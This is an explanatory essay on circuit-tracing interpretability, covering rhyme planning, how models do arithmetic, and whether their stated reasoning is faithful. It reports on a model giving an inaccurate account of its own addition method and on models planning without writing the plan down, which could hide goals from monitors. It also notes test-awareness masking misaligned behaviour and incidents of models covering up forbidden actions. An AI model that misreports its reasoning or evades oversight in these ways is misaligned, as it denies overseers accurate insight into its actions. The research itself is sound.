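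In the Aunt Sally example, one set of heads copies "Aunt" onto the first "Sally", which marks it as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features only where they affected the scores of the important heads (between 3% and 10% of all heads). The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

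For the multiple-choice question, researchers found heads that attend to options with an active "correct answer" feature. Suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to A or C changed the model's answer. The researchers could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the information coming from the question.

The most relevant result for stated reasoning came from yes-or-no questions. Asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it adds the numbers and compares the result with 23. They found features for numbers separated by intervals of 5, which some attention heads match directly with the "5" in the question. Other heads respond when the numbers don't match, as in 18 + 6 = 23. The same heads help the model judge whether a banana is yellow, and replacing a "yellow" feature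 with a "red" one in their inputs changed that answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention would have missed the matching that these heads do. If the model said it had reached its answer about 23 by adding 18 and 5, that explanation would probably be unfaithful.

The new method still only partly explains why a head attends to a particular position. Earlier positions compete for the head's attention, so a full explanation would include why the others received less of it. Kamath and colleagues calculate scores for all the positions but have to search by hand for the ones that mattered. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

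### How two steps become one

Error nodes at least show that something is missing. A transcoder can also produce a graph that looks complete but is wrong, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a network small enough to check by hand. (The title uses "unfaithful" to mean that the graph is inaccurate.) The network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It has to determine whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The researchers set its weights themselves, so they know that it does this in two steps. The first layer calculates

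e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If they are the other way round, f is 1 and e is 0, and if a and b are equal, both are 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer then calculates

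i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The four values add up to 2 only if both pairs differ, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, such as a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when the two values in a pair were the same, and set the corresponding intermediate value to zero.

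The real network uses the inputs to compute intermediate values, then uses those values to compute the answer. Cutting the link between the layers breaks this computation. In the cross-layer transcoder's version, the inputs produce the answer directly, and the intermediate values play no part in it. A researcher who saw only this version would conclude that the network had memorised a table. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can't write to later layers, recovered both steps.

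Training encourages this mistake because a single feature that writes to both layers reproduces the outputs as well as two separate features, one for each layer, and has a lower penalty. The tanh penalty on an active feature depends on the length of all its output vectors joined into one. By Pythagoras' theorem, joining two vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √2, or about 1.41. If the other quantities in the penalty are all 1, the single feature has a penalty of tanh(1.41) ≈ 0.89, while the two separate features have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52.

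A table needs a feature for each combination of inputs, but the penalty applies only to active features, so unused rows don't add to it. The number of rows is a more serious obstacle to using a table. With 20 inputs of this kind, there would be more than a million combinations, and a transcoder might then have to represent the intermediate steps. The toy network therefore proves that the error is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

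In real language models nobody knows the true circuit, so the researchers looked for signs of the same bias. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Comparably trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2 2B, the cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the prediction to features in the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders spread it fairly evenly across all layers.

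Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can also lead to opposite explanations of the same prediction. Gemma-2 2B correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT License for software, with "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features for words about selling. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features, and its graph suggested pure memorisation.

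The researchers could not be certain which graph was right, and they call their evidence preliminary. But when they inhibited the verb features, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell", and the effect was similar for a licence they had invented. The model could not have memorised that licence, so the result favours the per-layer explanation. Ameisen and colleagues had themselves noticed a milder example in their Copenhagen prompt, where per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph did not show this loop.

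### Which way the errors push a verdict

A transcoder that skips intermediate steps makes a model look more like a lookup table than it is. Suppose the toy network could also generate explanations of its answers, and correctly described comparing each pair and then combining the results. A researcher who trusted the graph would wrongly conclude that the combining step was made up, because the graph omits it. The graph would also support a false explanation that the network had memorized the answer. This error therefore biases the evidence against explanations that describe several steps, as most chains of thought do.

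Frozen attention and error nodes also hide steps that the model took. So finding a step in a graph and confirming it with an intervention is much better evidence than not finding a step. To conclude that a model used a different method from the one it described, researchers should find evidence of the other method, as Kamath and colleagues did with the intervals of 5, and not just fail to find the described one. Wrong labels are less predictable, since a researcher who expects a particular step may be too quick to name a feature after it.

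The Dallas example holds up well by this standard. Cross-layer transcoders are biased against intermediate steps, but the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku still showed "Texas", and swapping in "California" changed the answer. Researchers at other organisations then found the same step in Gemma-2 2B. The step is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one transcoder, though tools of similar design could share a bias.

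Agreement with findings from other methods is more reassuring. Earlier researchers had found pairs of attention heads in small models that continue repeated text by copying what followed the same word earlier. Kamath and colleagues traced a circuit with this arrangement for "Aunt Sally". The addition features that Ameisen and colleagues found also match rules of thumb that others had already identified. But researchers already knew to look for these fairly simple mechanisms, so finding them is weaker support for surprising claims about longer reasoning.

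Researchers can also avoid errors in the replacement model by not using one. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Preliminary audits at Goodfire, an interpretability company, suggest that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

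In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. In open models, the neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers, and steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. Cammarata calls the broader argument for using neurons a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could trace circuits without reconstruction error, but would still have to explain attention and label the neurons correctly.

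### How two teams now rank this work

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now starts with a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. Tools that break a model's activity into features still had a significant approximation error, which showed "no signs of going away". Most methods also struggled with long chains of thought and with models that use tools over many steps.

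Another of its reasons was self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have disabled. This makes the effect of the intervention hard to interpret. Kamath and colleagues suspected the same problem in the Aunt Sally experiment. When they froze the attention of the heads they were not changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

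Google DeepMind also gives an example of a simple method that worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector representing this recognition, which they had obtained from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The example is a fair argument against elaborate tools when researchers already know what to look for. Finding out how a model reached an answer is a different problem, and Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

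A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey, who also led the case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, explained that the company increasingly needs interpretability to investigate incidents such as models attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. Models are also doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought.

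That makes methods for looking inside models more necessary, even if complete circuits are no longer the main goal. Neither team's change of priorities refutes particular findings from circuit tracing. Google DeepMind lists among the field's real successes the discovery that models plan ahead without saying so, and notes that researchers needed only a very incomplete understanding of the models to make it.

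## Planning a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence that a model plans ahead without saying so comes from a two-line poem. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first, and a model that writes one token at a time could do this in two ways.

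The model could improvise, writing about hunger and looking for a word that rhymes with "grab it" only at the end of the line. Features for the sound of "grab it" and the meaning of the line would then combine at the last word, and the earlier words would not depend on which word that was. Alternatively, the model could plan, choosing a word such as "rabbit" before it started the line. Features for that word would then be active early, and changing them would alter the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

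Anthropic says the researchers expected the model to improvise and had set out to show that it didn't plan. So a hope of finding a plan is unlikely to have biased their reading of the graph.

### Two candidates at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back through the model and found that much of the path ran through the line break, which is a token of its own. Features active on the word "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These rhyme features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then promoted "say rabbit" features just before the last word.

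To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features in the original model and added a "green" feature found in another poem. They did this one token at a time and measured the effect on the final word. Only the change at the line break had any effect. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so there was nothing to suppress at other tokens, but the added "green" feature could have had an effect anywhere. This experiment used a single poem, though, and the paper doesn't give the strength of the intervention, as Jacopin points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026).

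When the researchers suppressed only "rabbit" and let the model write the whole line again, its lines ended in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the model had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes with "light", but both lead naturally to their last word.

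The 70% figure measures how often the model writes towards a planned word that researchers have injected at the line break, so it doesn't show how often the model plans a word on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. In the other half, either the transcoder had no features for the planned words or the model hadn't planned any.

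### Why the line says "like"

A line that begins "His hunger was" and ends in "rabbit" needs a comparison to make sense. In the attribution graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit", which can describe hunger without a comparison.

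The plan therefore affected a word three places before the rhyme. Improvisation would not explain this effect, because an improvising model would choose "like" for some other reason and only then choose an ending.

### Is it only association?

Carrots and rabbits often appear together in text, so a "rabbit" feature might be active at the line break just because the first line mentions a carrot, rather than because the model is planning to end the next line with "rabbit".

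Association alone doesn't explain the results, since "habit" has no particular connection with carrots and is a candidate only because of its sound. The model also represented "rabbit" and "habit" at once, and when researchers suppressed one, it wrote a line that suited the other. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe the model as able to consider several possible endings in advance and to work backward from an ending to the words before it.

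Hanna and Ameisen define a model as planning if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for it (backward planning). Predicting the future word from the model's vectors is not enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, anyone can predict its later numbers, but it needs no plan to write them. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but it would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

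The carrot couplet meets both conditions, but the definition is modest. It does not require the model to deliberate or to compare the merits of "rabbit" and "habit". A model that has simply learned to prepare for certain words in certain ways also meets it.

Models also show evidence of planning in much simpler cases than poetry. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters usually chose "an" where it was needed, while those with 1.7 billion or fewer always chose "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made the larger models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying such features by five made the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters much better at it. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed,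 so much of it must pass through intermediate steps rather than come from the features directly promoting "an" as a word that often goes with "accountant".

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that a model can plan ahead when writing computer code. They count a feature as part of a plan only if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the planned token. In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as element 1. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma, which left room for an instruction containing "1". When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its test. On similar tasks, the same model sometimes improvised instead of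 planning.

### Rhymes in open models

Nainani and colleagues also gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met their criteria for planning. Some features responded to the sounds of the rhyme and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to work this way, without planning the rhyme in advance.

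Jacopin tried to repeat the line-break experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's features at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next word. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected "around" but still ends with the poem's original rhyme.

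If the injected features only made a word more likely, the word would probably appear straight away, as it did in Jacopin's experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead usually put the word at the end of the line and wrote towards it, which is much better evidence of a plan. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, which favours features for saying a word immediately. He therefore ran another test without features, replacing the whole vector at the line break, in every layer, with the vector from a poem that was identical except for the rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. Jacopin thinks this limits how widely the finding about Claude, a far larger model, applies, but doesn't think it refutes the finding.

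In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more generous conclusion after studying 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's vectors over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages at a single token. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

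Maar and colleagues also checked whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the models to fill in the missing word. Even without the first line, every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

It seems too strong to say that the models choose a rhyming word before writing the line. In most of them, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line, where it may just change the sound the model later rhymes with. The missing-word test shows that the wording favours the rhyme, but a model could produce such wording by favouring a sound, without having chosen a word.

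Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on Qwen-3 and found little backward planning. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words these models wrote before the rhyme made it no more likely than their original words did. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the models towards the new rhyme during this test, which could have hidden a small effect of the wording. Their graphs still show how a model can rhyme with little planning. Near the end of the second line, features for the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve its sound. In a minority of couplets, though, the 14-billion-parameter model chose a word slightly early, for instance preparing for "night" by writing "in the".

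*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tests whether models use the rhyme information their vectors contain. Ma and Rui trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the coming rhyme word from the vector at the line break, and the probes worked well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They then replaced that vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing it at the most effective layer switched 63% of lines to the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%, based on five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost no lines switched. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break but relied on the last word of the first line instead.

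Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one. Maar and colleagues also found strong effects at the line break in Gemma2 9B. Both model family and size seem to affect whether a model stores its plan at the line break, so the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku may not hold for other models.

### Reading a rabbit in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing. Researchers took a vector from the model's middle layers at the line break and gave it to an activation oracle, a model trained to describe in plain language what another model's internal activity represents. The oracle described a children's rhyme with a "rabbit-related punchline" and suggested endings such as "Because he was a rabbit". It also misquoted the first line and invented a sentence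 about practising limericks.

This is weak evidence of a plan. The oracle is a language model, so it could have guessed "rabbit" from a vector that represented only a carrot and a nursery rhyme. Even if the vector represented a rabbit, Ma and Rui's results show that a model may not use what its vectors contain. The system card reports no intervention on the couplet.

Three months later, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reported one. Their tool pairs a model that describes a vector in words with another that rebuilds the vector from the description. The description of the line break in Opus 4.6 again mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt a vector from each version and subtracted the original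 from the edited one to get a difference, Δ. They then changed the model's real vector at the line break, h, to

h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the size of the change relative to the size of h. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". One line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The vector at the line break can therefore also influence the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but the evidence is less clear than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit also changed carrots to cheese, so part of the effect may come from the change of subject, though that would hardly explain "house". Replacing the whole vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6, but consistently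 produced "mouse" in Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that their tool may rebuild the vector imperfectly.

The descriptions also need checking. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the text the model had read. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes rather than trusting single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

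### A plan that nobody asked about

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet without explaining how. A reader who sees "His hunger was like" can't tell that the model chose "like" because it already planned to end the line with "rabbit". The text omits this plan but doesn't misdescribe it. The model would have given a false account if someone had asked how it wrote the line and it had said that it found the rhyme only when it reached the end.

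Hanna and Ameisen see a possible danger in such omissions, because a model that can plan without writing anything down could pursue a hidden goal without alerting people who monitor its text. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, and Haiku's plan covered only one seven-word line. A model would still have to use the written text to carry out a plan with many dependent steps, for the reasons Korbak and colleagues give. But the couplet shows that a model can choose how a line will end and then choose words that lead there. This misleads nobody in a poem, though it would be motivated reasoning if a model chose the steps of a worked calculation to reach an answer the user had suggested.

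## Adding 36 and 59, and explaining it

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer in one word what 36 + 59 is, and it wrote "95". When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1" and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method schools teach, and every step is correct. The researchers traced the calculation to find out whether the model had used this method.

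### What 10,000 sums show about a feature

Ameisen and colleagues gave the model every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the form "calc: 36+59=", and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. They plotted the results on a square, with the first number, or operand, along one side and the second along the other, and called this an operand plot. They took the idea from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which plotted single neurons this way.

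The pattern in the plot shows what a feature responds to. If a feature depends on only one of the numbers, it makes a straight stripe. If it depends on the sum, it makes a diagonal, because raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. The width of the diagonal shows how precise the feature is. These are some of the features that were active for 36 + 59:

| Active when | Pattern in the operand plot |
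|---|---|
| One number is near 57 | Broad stripe |
| One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | Single patch |
| The sum is near 92 | Broad diagonal band |
| One number ends in 9 | Thin stripes, ten apart |
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Grid of separate dots |
| The sum ends in 5 | Thin diagonals, ten apart |

For sums of this size, the plot describes a feature's behaviour completely.

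### Two paths to 95

In the attribution graph, the model works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate only has to be good enough to pick 95 over 85 and 105. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision, which narrows the estimate further.)

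Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path lookup table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. They also show why the model needs such a step. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold. If it reads the two numbers directly, the total is u(a) + v(b), with one contribution from each number. Suppose a feature should be active whenever the sum is 5, so it has to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. But

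[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. So no feature can detect a sum in a single step. But a feature can detect a particular pair of numbers, and a later feature can respond to any of the pairs that give the same sum.

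The researchers tested the two paths by inhibiting features in the original model. When they inhibited the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened but the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Inhibiting the features for the 9 in 59 produced 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Inhibiting the features for the numbers' sizes weakened the size path but left the last-digit path unaffected.

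### Where the explanation goes wrong

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the "95" in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, to check whether the model used a different method for a question in plain English than for "calc: 36+59=". They found the same set of features.

The model's explanation begins by adding 6 and 9 to get 15. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 from memory, as many people would, but the feature it used leads to a last digit of 5, not to the number 15.

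The next step in the explanation is to carry a 1 to the tens column. The graph has no such step, since the last-digit path passes nothing to the size path. Carrying is unnecessary because the model estimates the whole sum, not just the tens. An estimate near 92 already includes the ten that a pupil would carry.

In its explanation, the model then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, and puts this in front of the 5. Internally, it has no separate total for the tens column. It selects the number with the right last digit and roughly the right size.

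A step missing from a graph is weak evidence by itself, because circuit tracing misses many steps. Here, though, the graph also shows where the tens digit came from instead, and an intervention supports that account. If the 6-plus-9 features had supplied a carried 1, inhibiting them should have made the answer about ten too small. Instead, the model's answers spread over a range of about five. The answer 98 doesn't help settle this, because 9 + 9 would also carry a 1.

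### Learning to add and learning to explain

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a difference between how the model learned to explain addition and how it learned to do it. It learned to explain by imitating its training text, in which people who describe how they added two numbers often mention carrying. It learned to add through backpropagation, which calculates how to change each of the network's settings to make the correct next token more likely. Nobody specified a method, so training could reinforce any computation that produced the right number after the equals sign.

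The training text also could not have described the result. People wrote it before the model existed, and they were describing their own methods.

This account is plausible, but it is inferred from how training works. Lindsey and colleagues report tracing the answer in the conversation, not the explanation. Nikankin and colleagues provide some evidence about how models learn to calculate. They examined copies of an open model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different stages of training, and found that the simple rules it finally used for arithmetic accumulated gradually. Disabling 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer reduced its accuracy to almost zero at every stage they tested. They found no sign that the model had first learned a more orderly method and then abandoned it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), among other work, examines whether further training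 could connect a model's explanations to its calculations.

### The same feature in a journal's date

The 6-plus-9 feature is also active in text that contains no sums, such as a list of academic references that ends with "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995", where 36 is the journal's volume number and 1995 is the year. For a journal that began in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, the year is 1959 plus the volume number. Predicting the year of volume 36 therefore means adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

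Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model predicted the year 1995 and found five features they recognised from simple sums. These worked with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the 6-plus-9 feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

This is strong evidence that the feature does what its label describes. The researchers had identified it from sums, and it then had the predicted effect in a reference list, where the model had to infer that it should add. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, at the point where the model had to predict that an observation starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. The previous observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

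The model can also use a sum without writing it down. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer "9", as they would in a simple sum, but they also activated features that used the 9 as an intermediate result.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found similar reuse in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its internal activity from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model never wrote a month. In more than 60% of cases, it wrote the number they predicted, such as 14, or that number plus 100.

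### How other models add

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each make some answers more likely. For example, when Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68, one neuron promotes all the answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to particular last digits, and the model gives the right answer, 158, because many of these neurons promote it. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these followed a rule the researchers could recognise. Disabling all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, though the other rules could partly make up for the loss.

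Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. In three open models, they found that the vector for a number a largely consists of the quantities

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a clock that goes round once every T numbers. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On the clock with T = 10, each number is 36 degrees further round than the last, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at 180 degrees, the position for 5. On the clock with T = 100, the same sum leaves the hand at 342 degrees, the position for 95. But neighbouring numbers on that clock are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would give the wrong answer, and the faster clocks help correct it.

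Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the models add the angles, and they accept that the clocks may be only one of several methods a model uses at once. The clocks also explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B than of the two older models.

The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that follows the clock with T = 10 responds to every sum with a particular last digit, which is also one of the simple rules in the bag. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Disabling only these neurons reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that match the simple rules and others that resemble the clocks, but some fit the clocks badly, such as a feature for sums that start with 9.

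Components that track the last digit also appear without Anthropic's transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced all 10,000 sums through a version of Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons. For each last digit, they found a neuron whose influence on the answer predicted well, and in some cases almost perfectly, which sums ended in that digit. An automatic labelling system had missed this role, describing the neuron for sums ending in 1 as responding to the word "and" before lists.

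Whether models carry is less clear. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Modular Arithmetic*. They found largely separate groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds, which is closer to the schoolbook method than Haiku's estimate of the whole sum. While the model was calculating 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add up to 12. If these neurons also carried the 1, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the intervention mostly favoured 572, which has the new last digit but the old tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that another mechanism probably handles carrying, so their result doesn't show that the model never carries.

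*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) presents contrary evidence. Simple classifiers could tell from the vectors in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an addition problem involved carrying, with almost perfect accuracy by layer 19. But classifiers could also identify the answer by about that layer, so the information about carrying may be a by-product of having the answer, and the experiment doesn't show that the model used it.

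A model may also do something similar to carrying without following the schoolbook steps. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. It writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to allow for the columns to the right before it has written them. Their contribution to a column is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. For the tens column of 36 + 59, Φ is 15/10 = 1.5, and rounding down gives the 1 that a pupil would carry. Wen and colleagues argue that the model makes a slightly inaccurate estimate of Φ and then rounds it. This would explain why its wrong digits are often off by one, and why the errors occur mainly where Φ is close to a whole number. A pupil who carries whole numbers would have no particular trouble with those cases.

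These studies used different models, tools and number lengths, so some of their disagreements may reflect real differences between models. None of them found a model that adds the ones, carries, and then adds the tens.

### Could the explanation be true at another level?

One defence of the model's explanation is that it describes the calculation at a higher level than that of the circuit. A spreadsheet adds in binary, but it is still true that it added up the expenses. Every explanation simplifies, so it would be unreasonable to call all higher-level descriptions unfaithful.

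*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) comes close to doing so. It argues that a real explanation of the mechanism would refer to things like the training data, parameters or activations behind the answer. This standard is too strict. If Claude had said that it estimated the total at a little over 90 and remembered that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5, that explanation would be largely faithful without mentioning activations.

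A high-level description of a method is true if its steps correspond to something in the system and changing one of them has the effect the description predicts. "Dallas is in Texas" passes this test, because replacing Texas with California changed the answer to Sacramento. Researchers found nothing in the circuit that corresponds to the carried 1, and interfering with the features that should have produced it did not lower the answer by ten, so the carried 1 fails the test. Anyone who used the explanation to predict the model's mistakes would expect it to sometimes omit the carry and answer 85, but its method seems more likely to fail through a poor estimate or a wrong last digit.

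The model's explanation works better as a justification. "How did you get that?" can be a request to show that an answer is right, and a teacher who had found 95 at a glance might well respond by working through the columns. As a response to that request, the model's reply is excellent because it proves that the answer is 95. But "I added" and "carried" are claims about what happened, and a reader can't tell from the wording that the reply is only a demonstration.

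People can't report their neural processes either, which is another defence of Claude's explanation. Most people could not say how they recall that 6 + 9 is 15. But a pupil who carries a 1 does so deliberately, and often writes it down, so the pupil can report it without knowing anything about neurons. A pupil who estimated the answer and then claimed to have carried would be wrong for the same reason as Claude.

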